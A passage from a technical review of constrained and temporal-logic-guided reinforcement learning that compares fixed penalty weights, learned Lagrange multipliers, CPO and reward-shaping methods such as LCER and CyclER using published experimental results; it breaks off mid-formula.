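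Their method estimates the average cost over the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. It assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, so the estimate for the worst half is the mean plus about 0.8 standard deviations. A policy with a mean cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 has an estimated cost of 7.4, just within the limit. The estimate for the worst 90% of outcomes is 5.6.

The table compares their agents with worst-case SAC, an existing method that also considers the worst outcomes. Each average is over two seeds:

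| Driver | Compliance with all rules | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID PPO, worst 50% | 0.91 | 91.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| PID PPO, worst 90% | 0.89 | 91.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Worst-case SAC, worst 50% | 0.91 | 47.3% | 4.0% | 45.9% |
| Worst-case SAC, worst 90% | 0.91 | 81.0% | 2.4% | 11.3% |

Recorded human drivers had a compliance rate of only 0.42, mainly because they broke the speed rule, and unconstrained agents had a rate of 0. The constraint therefore had a large effect here, unlike in the PPO-LTL experiments. But the test does not isolate the benefit of PID control, because Wang and colleagues did not run their method with an ordinary multiplier. They also set $K_D$ to zero, so their controller used only the proportional and integral terms. When they set the cost limit to zero to forbid violations, training did not converge.

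### Trust-region updates

A learned multiplier allows violations while it is still adjusting. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced, instead applies the limit at every policy update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of the problem that CPO solves to find each parameter change $\Delta\theta$:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C+b^\top\Delta\theta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta.$$

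Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the return and the cost, so the first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a parameter change alters the action probabilities. The second constraint defines a trust region in which the linear predictions should be reasonably accurate. Before accepting an update, CPO checks it on the sampled data and shortens the step if necessary.

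For example, take two parameters with return gradient $g=(1,1)$, cost gradient $b=(1,0)$, a cost exactly at the limit, and a trust region of radius 0.2. Without the cost constraint, the best step is $(0.14,\,0.14)$, which raises the return by 0.28 but also raises the cost by 0.14. CPO takes the step $(0,\,0.2)$, which raises the return by 0.2 and leaves the predicted cost unchanged. If the cost started 0.3 above the limit, no single step within the region could bring it back to the limit.

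Because the predictions are approximate, the real cost can still exceed the limit. The 2017 paper bounds the excess by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this equals $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If the cost is a failure probability, which can't exceed 1, the bound says something useful only when $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007.

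Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier Safety Gym comparison in which simple multiplier methods did at least as well as CPO. On a simulated car task in *Saute RL*, the average safety cost during training was 19.88 without a constraint, 16.75 with CPO, 16.65 with an ordinary multiplier and 13.72 with a PID multiplier. The *Saute RL* method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the policy's inputs, reduced it to 0.22.

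No published work appears to apply CPO itself to a temporal-logic specification. Despite its title, Wang and colleagues' paper uses a multiplier. A designer could use CPO by training on the augmented state and assigning a cost of 1 to each failed run. But if every run in a batch fails, the sampled costs are identical and the estimate of $b$ contains no information about how to reduce them. CPO would then need some other way to find its first successful runs, as SAC did in the stabilisation task.

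## How a fixed penalty differs from a constraint

Instead of learning a multiplier, the designer can choose the weight before training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on walking robots, describes the usual practice of tuning such weights by hand or by automated search and then keeping them fixed. The resulting objective looks almost the same as the Lagrangian, but it defines a different problem.

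### What happens to the threshold

With a penalty weight $w$, the agent trains on

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)+w\,\Pr(\pi\models\varphi).$$

Subtracting $w$ for every failed run ranks policies the same way as adding $w$ for every successful run, because the two objectives differ only by the constant $w$. Some designers use expected robustness instead of the probability of satisfying the requirement.

Fixing the penalty weight removes the threshold $p$, which determines whether a learned multiplier rises or falls. The weight sets only how much a failed run counts relative to the return. If the return is minus the fuel used in litres, a weight of 60 means that one failed run counts as much as using 60 litres.

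Consider again the patrol policies X, Y and Z, which succeed with probability 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 and use 40, 20 and 12 litres:

| Penalty weight | Best policy | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 47 | Z | 0.80 |
| 47 to 1,000 | Y | 0.97 |
| Above 1,000 | X | 0.99 |

A designer who wants at least 95% success can use any weight in the middle range, but finding that range takes trial runs. The range also moves when the environment changes. On soft ground that doubles fuel use, the boundaries become 94 and 2,000. A weight of 60 then selects Z, even though Y still meets the same requirement.

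Some policies are not optimal at any weight. Suppose a fifth policy succeeds with probability 0.90 and uses 17 litres. If the robot must follow one of these policies on every run, this one uses the least while reaching 90%. But it beats Z only when the weight is above 50 and beats Y only when the weight is below 43, so no weight selects it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-variable problem with the same defect, in which every weight selects one of two extremes instead of the constrained solution.

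Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured how well a weight transfers. They controlled heating and ventilation in simulated buildings, where room temperatures had to stay within a comfort band at low energy cost and carbon emissions. One set of tests used a controller that plans each step with a model of the building. It is not model-free, but it solves each step's problem almost exactly, so the results show the effect of the weight without the noise of training. The table compares the penalty with a hard limit on temperature. The score combines discomfort, energy cost and emissions, and a positive change means a worse result:

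| Penalty weight | Change on 30 training scenarios | Change on 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | −0.2% | +3.9% |
| 3,000 | +7.5% | +379% |

The penalty weight that worked best on the training scenarios was slightly too low for the new buildings, and in Phoenix it made the score 11.6% worse. This happened because the right multiplier, also called the shadow price, varies with the building and the climate.

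### Penalising only the shortfall

In Chen and colleagues' tests, a weight far above the shadow price did no harm, because their penalty applies only outside the comfort band. The objective above has no such limit, since it keeps paying for satisfaction beyond $p$. A designer can penalise only the shortfall instead:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-w\max\{0,\ p-\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)\}.$$

In the earlier choice between policies A and B, any $w$ above 2 now makes the correct 40% mixture the unique optimum. The weight only has to exceed the shadow price. Optimisation theorists call this the exact-penalty property.

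The maximum applies to the success rate over many runs, so the agent cannot compute this penalty from one run. It has to estimate the rate and apply the weight only while the estimate is below $p$. The threshold therefore stays in the problem, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism of fixed penalties. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by learning a multiplier and raising a penalty factor while violations remain large. The penalty factor has a cap that relies on the exact-penalty property.

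### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers also add rewards purely to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every augmented state and adds this reward to each step:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

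$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total extra reward reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy cannot influence the starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

For the patrol, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the region the robot should visit next, which the automaton state identifies. Ignoring discounting, a robot that moves from 5 metres away to 3 earns 2 points and loses them if it goes back, so driving back and forth at the border earns no net reward. But if the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, runs that end close to a region score higher, and the best policy can change.

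Such a reward cannot enforce a requirement. If parking is the best policy for saving fuel, it remains the best with any potential. A penalty is useful because it changes the ranking of policies, and a designer can add a potential to help the agent find the new best policy sooner. Shah and colleagues use a similar-looking reward based on differences in robustness between successive states, but the cancellation above does not apply because their reward omits the discount factor and depends on which path through the automaton the run turns out to follow.

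### A weight that is large enough

For the priority problem, which puts satisfaction first and return second, Shah and colleagues prove that a fixed weight can suffice. They measure satisfaction by $V_\pi$, the value with eventual discounting. Suppose every policy that misses the highest value $V_{\max}$ misses it by more than some gap $\epsilon>0$, and let each step's reward lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. If

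$$w>\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

then any policy that maximises $J_R(\pi)+wV_\pi$ has the highest return among the policies that reach $V_{\max}$. The proof takes two steps:

1. Every return lies between $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Giving up $V_{\max}$ therefore gains at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in return, but costs more than $w\epsilon$, which is larger.
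2. The best policy must therefore reach $V_{\max}$. All policies that do so have the same $wV_\pi$, so the best of them is the one with the highest return.

With a reward range of 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the weight must exceed $1/(0.01\times0.01)=10{,}000$. If eventual discounting also uses a factor of 0.99, $V_\pi$ can reach 100 and the weighted term can reach 1,000,000, while returns differ by at most 100. A neural-network critic with an error of 0.01% could then be wrong by as much as 100, the whole range of returns.

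The bound covers the worst case, so a much smaller weight may work. The bound does not help with the threshold problem, because a large enough weight selects X in the patrol example even when Y already meets the threshold.

### Can the gap exist when policies are random?

The theorem depends on $\epsilon$, and Shah and colleagues note that a finite set of policies always has a gap. But neural-network policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Whether a gap remains depends on whether the agent can correct its mistakes.

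Suppose the agent makes a single irreversible choice between an endless series of accepting visits, worth 100, and a dead end, worth 0. A policy that picks the dead end with probability $\delta$ has $V_\pi=100(1-\delta)$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, there is no gap between 100 and the values of policies that sometimes pick the dead end.

Suppose the agent can instead wait and face the same choice at the next step. A policy that goes ahead with probability 0.001 at each step will eventually do so. Eventual discounting ignores the delay, so $V_\pi=100$. Only a policy that never goes ahead has a value of 0. The gap is therefore 100, even though policies can be random. This relies on the policy using the same probabilities every time, as Shah and colleagues assume. A policy that tosses one coin at the start and waits forever on "tails" would remove the gap.

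The theorem's conclusion can still hold without a gap. In the irreversible choice, the dead end can add at most 100 to the return, so any weight above 1 makes $\delta=0$ the best option. The same reasoning applies to bounded runs with finitely many states and actions if the satisfaction probability replaces $V_\pi$. In that case, some policy that maximizes the weighted sum takes one fixed action in each augmented state at each step. There are finitely many such policies, so the designer can use the gap among them.

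In continuous control, there may be no finite weight that maximises the probability of success. Suppose a robot drives $x$ metres from a cliff edge, which uses $x$ litres of fuel, and slips over the edge with probability $e^{-x}$. With a penalty of $w$ per fall, the best distance is $\ln w$, and the probability of falling is $1/w$. A weight of 100 leaves a 1% risk and a weight of 10,000 leaves 0.01%. Each increase moves the robot further from the edge, but the probability of success never reaches its upper limit of 1, because no policy attains it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this case, in which a growing weight keeps favouring satisfaction of the requirement regardless of the return.

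They therefore tune the weight by hand. In FlatWorld, their three-region patrol task, small bonus areas supplied the ordinary reward. The table shows the results of their sweep, where an accepting visit means one completed round:

| Penalty weight | Accepting visits | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The agent ignored the specification at the two lower weights and followed it at the two higher ones, where its return fell by almost half. Raising the weight from 300 to 400 changed the return little relative to the standard deviations, which were 9.0 and 7.3. An agent trained on the specification alone made 2.2 visits and collected a return of 27.4, so the return could not have fallen much further.

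The results look more like a switch between two kinds of behaviour than a gradual trade-off, although four weights on one task are too few to show where the switch occurs. Shah and colleagues say they have no systematic way to find the weight. One strategy they suggest is to keep raising it until the agent satisfies the specification often enough. This is a manual version of a multiplier update, and each increase requires a full training run.

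### Funnels and tubes

Some STL methods turn the formula's deadlines into a reward at every step. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit that tightens over time, called a funnel. Let $\psi$ be the condition inside the temporal operator and $\rho_{\max}$ its highest possible robustness. The reward is

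$$r_t=\rho_\psi(s_t)-\big[\rho_{\max}-h(t)\big],\qquad h(t)=(h_0-h_\infty)e^{-lt}+h_\infty.$$

The bracketed term is a minimum robustness that rises as $h(t)$ shrinks. The designer chooses $l$ so that this minimum reaches zero exactly when the condition must hold.

In one test, a robot had to stay within 2 units of a point from step 900 to step 1,300. Robustness is then 2 minus the distance, and the reward is $h(t)$ minus the distance, so $h(t)$ is the distance allowed before the reward turns negative. If the robot can start up to 12 units away and $h_\infty$ is 0.5, the allowed distance is 12 at the start, 4.7 at step 450, 2 at step 900 and 1.1 at step 1,300. A robot that stays 1.5 units from the point therefore satisfies the formula but receives a negative reward by the end.

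The policy needs the current time but no other memory. The designer has to choose an arrival time for "eventually" in advance. The method handles "always", "eventually", "eventually always" and conjunctions of these, but not "eventually" inside "always", so it cannot handle the patrol.

Saxena and colleagues report that the robot did not learn the task from robustness alone, without the funnel. They also compared their method with Venkataraman and colleagues' flags on a task that required the robot to stay within 1 unit of a point. With almost equal computing time, the funnel gave a robustness of 0.938 and the flags 0.102. Both runs satisfied the formula, and the flag method never rewards a wider margin, so the difference shows that the funnel met the requirement by a wider margin, not that it succeeded more often. The paper gives one value per method and no success rates.

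The reward printed for the pendulum task contains an error. The pendulum must be upright and almost still, but the formula subtracts the smaller of the two deviations from the tolerance instead of the larger, so a pendulum that spins quickly through the upright position would count as meeting the condition.

The moving tubes in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* limit the state itself instead of its robustness. A separate program first constructs a tube such that any run inside it satisfies the formula. For a ball-shaped tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward is

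$$k\big(r(t)-\lVert s_t-c(t)\rVert\big).$$

For a box-shaped tube, the reward is a weighted sum of the distances to the nearer wall in each dimension, where a distance counts as negative if the state is outside the walls. The sum can be positive even when the state is outside the box. For example, in a two-dimensional box 2 units wide on each side, with both weights equal to 1, a state that is 0.5 outside in one dimension and central in the other scores $-0.5+1=0.5$.

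The 2026 tests covered a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. Constructing the tubes took about a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The cart-pole briefly left its box-shaped tube while the cart had to hold its first target position. The paper points out that the policy recovered, whereas some analytical controllers fail outright in this situation, but acknowledges that a brief exit could cause a collision. Leaving the tube does not by itself violate the formula, since the tube covers only some of the runs that satisfy it. The paper reports example trajectories rather than success rates.

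Both methods sum signed margins, so a long stay near the centre can offset a short exit. Neither paper proves that the trained policy satisfies the formula, and neither includes a second objective such as fuel use. A designer who added one would have to weigh it against the margin. A tube also fixes one schedule in advance, even if another would use less fuel.

### Fixed and learned weights on the same signal

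No published experiment appears to compare a fixed weight with a learned one on the same temporal-logic signal. Shah and colleagues tested only fixed weights, and Ikemoto and Ushio tested only learned weights. The PPO-LTL driving tests changed the policy's inputs as well as the weight, so they don't isolate the weight's effect.

The nearest test uses a requirement that the agents must meet by the end of a run. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), several agents had to collect all the available data and then reach their final positions. Over 30 trials each, PPO agents with a learned multiplier needed an average of 18.1 steps, compared with 27.8 for agents with no penalty and 105.8 for agents with a large fixed penalty on failed runs. The fixed penalty was worse than none, which shows that a penalty can be too large to learn from, but the result does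 not show how a well-chosen one would have done.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made a fairer comparison by training PPO agents with a wide range of fixed weights on four simulated navigation tasks, with ten seeds each and a cost limit of 25. The best fixed weight was the one at which the average cost met the limit. It differed from task to task, and higher weights reduced the return. The ordinary multiplier update performed as well as this weight on two tasks and better on the other two.

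With perfect training, a learned multiplier should not beat the best fixed weight. Spoor and colleagues attribute its advantage in practice to the course of training. This may be because an agent whose multiplier starts low can learn the task before the constraint has much effect. PID control reduced the swings in the multiplier, but it needed careful tuning and did not consistently improve results.

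Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in their building simulator, again with PPO. The fixed weight was the one in the official score, about four times the shadow price, so in theory it should have been high enough. The table gives losses per step in thousandths:

| Training steps | Fixed: total loss | Fixed: discomfort | Learned: total loss | Learned: discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
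| 50,000 | 92.3 | 21.9 | 93.2 | 21.3 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 5.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 10.1 | 37.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.6 |

The agent with the fixed weight never learned to keep the rooms comfortable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak because all the rooms in a building shared one reward. The learned multiplier amplified that signal, reaching 61 and 50 times its starting value in the two long runs. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed weight of that size, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from adapting the weight and how much came from making it larger.

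The multiplier also kept rising, because during training the agents met the discomfort threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. On held-out scenarios, the final policies, including the one with the lowest loss, still violated the constraint, with discomfort at least three times the threshold.

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), learned multipliers also produced fewer and smaller violations than any of several fixed weights.

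Outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a learned multiplier. None of the weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The classifier trained with a learned multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but the range of acceptable weights was clearly much narrower than the range of acceptable step sizes.

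### When each one makes sense

A fixed penalty is easier to implement. The agent maximises one unchanging sum, so any standard algorithm applies, a single critic is enough and no multiplier can overshoot. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, a high initial multiplier or learning rate can reduce the reward, while low values can lead to violations. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also found that multiplier methods were sensitive to the learning rate. The paper's method uses a fixed factor, and its learning curves were almost identical once that factor was large enough.

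A stated threshold does not guarantee compliance either. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents with a learned multiplier and a 1% violation budget controlled a simulated pendulum. Their violation rate was 8% at the best point in training and 43% at the end. The final rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across seeds, so some seeds must have violated the limit almost all the time and others hardly ever.

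A weight is also the right choice when the loss from a failure is known. If a failed patrol is as bad for the operator as using 500 litres of fuel, the total expected loss is equivalent to 45 litres for X, 35 for Y and 112 for Z, so the operator should choose Y and doesn't need a threshold. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues recalculated their scores with comfort valued below its shadow price, a suitable penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. Penalties also work better when no policy can meet the requirement, because a multiplier then grows without limit until the return hardly matters, though the designer can take this growth as a sign that the threshold may be unreachable.

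Constraints suit requirements that come from outside the training process, such as a rule that at most 5% of patrols may fail. The designer can enter that number directly, and it keeps its meaning when the ground, the robot or the scale of the reward changes. A fixed weight may have to change with them, as Meng and colleagues' avoidance penalty did between environments. Finding the right weight can also take several training runs. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, halving a neural network's number of parameters took seven runs with fixed weights, whereas a learned multiplier can do it in one. In their measurements, the multiplier added only 2% to 5% to the time per run.

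Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. Lowering a threshold from 95% to 90% openly relaxes the requirement, and anyone can check a policy against the stated figure. A change in penalty weight from 60 to 40 looks like routine tuning in a list of training settings, but it may relax the requirement by more. In the patrol example, success falls from 97% to 80%.

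## Learning when satisfaction is rare

Every method described so far needs some successful runs to learn from. In FlatWorld, the three-region patrol task from Shah and colleagues, the automaton reaches its accepting state only after the agent has visited red, green and yellow without entering blue. The agent also gets an ordinary reward immediately for entering small purple areas. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained agent completes a round on 1 run in 1,000. A batch of 128 runs, the size Shah and colleagues used, then has a 12% chance of containing at least one success. In the other batches, the specification term is 0 for every run, so increasing its weight has no effect. The update then depends only on the purple-area reward, and complete rounds become even rarer as the agent learns to stay near those areas.

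A learned multiplier doesn't solve this problem, because multiplying a satisfaction reward of 0 still gives 0. Ikemoto and Ushio's pre-training phase keeps the ordinary reward from distracting the agent, but the agent must still find its first success by chance. In their work on differentiable simulation, Bozkurt and colleagues call this blind exploration the main hurdle in learning from LTL.

### Replaying a run from other automaton states

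Voloshin and colleagues use the fact that the designer knows the automaton completely, even though the environment is unknown. Their method, LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER), stores each real step once for every automaton state the agent could have been in. Suppose the agent enters yellow when the automaton requires red next, so the real step receives no reward. If the automaton had required yellow next, the same movement would have completed the round, so the algorithm also stores a copy with that automaton state and a reward of 1. The copy is a valid sample because the automaton state does not affect how the agent moves.

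FlatWorld's automaton has five states, so each step produces five entries. The agent can learn the last leg of the round first, and the critic's estimates then pass that leg's value back to the earlier legs.

Policy-gradient algorithms need whole runs, so for them LCER changes the automaton state at the start of a run and recalculates the states that follow. It also adds versions of the run with a jump at each moment when the automaton allows one. These runs fit PPO imperfectly because PPO is designed for actions sampled from the current policy. The policy chose these actions given the original automaton state and might have chosen others given the relabelled one.

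In Voloshin and colleagues' tests, where satisfaction was the only objective, LCER sped up learning on every task except a simple driving simulation, or four of five. But relabelling cannot produce a visit to a region that the agent never reached. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) found LCER ineffective when the regions were hard to reach from the starting point. When the researchers moved the regions closer, LCER did as well as their own exploration method.

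### Scoring partial progress with CyclER

Shah and colleagues pay for partial progress directly. Their method, Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), works as follows:

1. Before training, list every loop-free path through the automaton from its initial state to an accepting state, and every loop-free cycle from one accepting state to the next.
2. After each run, cut the run at its visits to accepting states.
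3. Score the first piece against every path and each later piece against every cycle. A path or cycle with $n$ transitions pays $1/n$ for each of its transitions that the run takes, but only the first time.
4. Keep the path or cycle with the highest total for each piece, and give its rewards to the steps that earned them. The last piece counts even if the run ended before it reached an accepting state.

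In Shah and colleagues' FlatWorld example, the agent visits red and then green, and the run ends before it reaches yellow. Without shaping, the run earns nothing. The automaton has three loop-free paths to its accepting state:

| Path | Reward for red | Reward for green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three regions at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, then green and yellow at once | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

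CyclER keeps the last path, so red and green earn 1/3 each. The first two paths are impossible because the regions do not overlap, but the algorithm works without this information because it tries every path and keeps whichever fits the run best.

The impossible paths still distort the reward. If the run had ended after red, the second path would have given the highest total, 1/2. Continuing to green therefore raises the total by only 1/6, and the reward for red falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Yellow then adds 1/3. Further progress never lowers the total, but the agent gains less from some steps than from others.

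Some automata contain a loop that shares a transition with an accepting cycle but never reaches an accepting state. Without the first-time rule, an agent could go round that loop forever and collect reward each time. CyclER therefore records which transitions the run has taken since it last visited an accepting state, and gives this record to the policy as an extra input.

### Paying for each step towards the next region

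The reward of $1/n$ arrives only when the automaton moves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that for a specification such as "eventually always $x$", with a hard-to-reach $x$, it is no denser than the unshaped reward. Their second version therefore uses robustness. Let $\rho(s)$ be the robustness of the condition for the next transition on the path. A step from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$\frac{\rho(s')-\rho(s)}{n\,(\rho_{\max}-\rho_{\min})}.$$

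In the experiments, the robustness of "in the red region" is the negative of the agent's distance to that region. If the largest possible distance is 10 and the path has three transitions, moving from 4 units away to 3 earns a reward of $1/30$, and moving back loses the same amount. Between two automaton transitions, the agent's total reward depends only on how much closer it has come to the region.

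The printed formula has an extra condition that restricts this reward to steps where the automaton takes the transition. That would defeat the reward's purpose, and the paper's worked example also rewards steps that only bring the agent closer to green. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the example.

### The comparison in three environments

Shah and colleagues trained PPO agents in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot environments. In ZonesEnv, a robot must keep visiting four coloured regions, and hazard areas carry a small negative reward. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and bonus areas supply the ordinary reward. CyclER used robustness in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv but not in FlatWorld.

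They compared it with LCER and with two rewards based on the robustness of the specification as a whole. One, labelled TLTL after Li, Vasile and Belta's truncated linear temporal logic, scores the complete run at its end. The other, BHNR, which Balakrishnan and Deshmukh proposed in 2019, scores a window of the run. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, with the ordinary return in brackets:

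| Training reward | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER and ordinary | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| LCER and ordinary | 0 (103.4) | 0 (−3.8) | 0 (118.8) |
| LCER only | 0.8 (30.8) | 0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |
| TLTL and ordinary | not tested | 0 (−4.0) | 0 (9.6) |
| BHNR and ordinary | not tested | 0 (−0.8) | 0 (35.8) |

The results come from five seeds and use the best policy from each training run, which overstates how well every method typically performs. LCER with both rewards collected the highest returns in FlatWorld and ButtonsEnv but never completed a round in either. In FlatWorld, its agents found clusters of purple areas and stayed there. Its weight on the specification was 1,000, compared with 400, 200 and 100 for CyclER, so a low weight does not explain the failure.

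Removing the ordinary reward helped LCER in two environments, but not enough to match CyclER. One FlatWorld agent trained with LCER completed one round, then turned back and made no obvious progress towards a second. LCER performs better on shorter tasks. Shah and colleagues repeated Voloshin and colleagues' two-region version of FlatWorld, again without the ordinary reward. LCER learned this task consistently, but CyclER learned it faster and completed more rounds.

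The definition of robustness explains why the TLTL reward failed. At the last step of a finite run, "eventually red" depends only on the final state. "Always" takes the minimum over all steps, and "eventually" covers fewer states as the end approaches, so the last step sets the minimum. In ZonesEnv, the score for the whole run is therefore minus the distance from the robot's final position to the farthest of the four regions. The best policy under that score parks the robot at a central point, and completing two rounds earns no more than completing none. BHNR probably had the same problem, because Shah and colleagues selected windows of 700 and 750 steps for it, which were as long as the training runs.

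These tests show that distance information alone is not enough. It is unclear how much this information helps CyclER in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, because nobody ran the version without robustness in those environments.

Adding the ordinary reward to CyclER in FlatWorld raised the return from 27.4 to 45.3, while accepting visits fell from 2.2 to 2.0. The standard deviations for visits were 0.4 and 0.3, so the drop in satisfaction is uncertain. The gain in return is more convincing, and the plotted routes support it, since only the agent trained on both rewards detoured to the purple areas. The size of the gain is less certain, because the same paper's weight sweep reported a return of 34.3 at the same weight of 400.

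Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, reran CyclER and LCER on a simulated four-legged robot, again without an ordinary reward. CyclER's average reward was 0.072 and LCER's was 0.057. With five seeds and standard deviations of 0.022 and 0.033, the difference is smaller than its standard error. The paper's own method, which uses no automaton, averaged 0.091. It trains a network to predict whether the run so far will go on to satisfy the specification, and gives that network's internal features to the policy as memory. It learned more slowly than CyclER and LCER because it had no shaped reward.

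In the same paper, Brozovich and colleagues tested a task in which the agent must complete one errand $n$ times and then another errand $n$ times. LTL cannot express this task, and no finite automaton can track it for unlimited $n$. They gave CyclER an automaton that could count to 15, which needed 137 states. CyclER reached $n=2$, while their own method reached $n=9$ on four of five seeds and $n=1$ on the fifth.

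### What CyclER's guarantee assumes

Shah and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest CyclER value has nearly the highest satisfaction probability. As with the unshaped reward under eventual discounting, the difficulty is a run that completes many rounds and then fails. The proof assumes a number $M$ such that, under every policy, failing runs make their last accepting visit by step $M$. The scaled value $(1-\gamma)V_\pi$ then differs from the satisfaction probability by at most $\varepsilon$ if

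$$\gamma \ge (1-\varepsilon)^{1/(M+1)}.$$

With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the discount must be at least 0.9995. At 0.99, the error could be as large as 0.64. As with the earlier bound, this assumption can fail when there are infinitely many policies.

The proof also requires every completed round to give a reward of exactly 1, which is not true of the version with robustness. If three regions lie 4 units apart and the largest distance is 10, a round gives $3\times 4/30 = 0.4$, and a round between more distant regions gives more. The guarantee therefore covers the reward used in FlatWorld but not the one used in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv.

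Shah and colleagues derive their objective from a constraint, but CyclER uses the fixed, hand-tuned weight described in the previous section. CyclER gives the learner feedback about the specification but doesn't enforce a chosen probability of satisfying it.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) apply the potential-based shaping described in the previous section to LTL. Their potential rises as the agent gets closer to the current goal on an accepting path and falls as the agent gets closer to something it must avoid. They set the potential to zero when a run terminates.

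The measure of closeness can be rough. For "the robot is holding the cube", the distance from gripper to cube is enough, because the true-or-false label determines when the condition holds. Combining conditions takes more care. If the arm must hold a cube at a target position, taking the smaller of the two closeness values, as robustness does for "and", draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore ask the designer to mark conditions that persist once achieved, such as holding an object, so that the potential can guide the agent to satisfy those first.

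On a simulated arm that picks and places cubes, this raised success rates from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%, depending on the specification. It made little difference in two simpler navigation environments, where the agents found the goals without help. Cloete and colleagues also tried a potential that depends only on the automaton state, but this was not sufficient. Such a potential stays constant while the gripper approaches the cube, so it gives no feedback until the grasp succeeds. CyclER without robustness has the same limitation. The tests had no separate reward, such as fuel, so they don't show how well the guidance works when there is a competing objective.

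### Separating goals from safety constraints

In CyclER's basic version, an agent that enters the blue region loses only the rewards it would have collected later. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) extracts from the automaton both what the agent should reach and what it should avoid, and treats the two separately.

For each automaton state, the algorithm first finds the transitions into traps, which are states from which acceptance is unreachable. The safety constraint for that state is the negation of these transitions' conditions. The remaining outgoing transitions give the current goals. In the task "reach $g_1$ or $g_2$ without entering $u$, then reach $g_3$", the goals are first $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the constraint is to stay out of $u$. In the second stage, the goal is $g_3$ and there is no constraint, so the agent may cross $u$.

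The policy receives the current goals as an input, which makes hindsight experience replay possible. When a run fails to reach $g_1$, the algorithm stores it again as if the place where it ended had been the goal, and recalculates the rewards. The agent thus learns from every run how to reach some location. This method can learn even from runs that reached none of the regions because it changes the goal's location, whereas LCER changes the automaton state in a stored step.

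A second critic, $Q_c$, handles safety. It estimates the lowest safety margin $c$ that the run will reach from now on, instead of a sum of costs. Its training target is

$$\gamma_c\min\{c,\ Q_c(s',a')\}+(1-\gamma_c)\,c,$$

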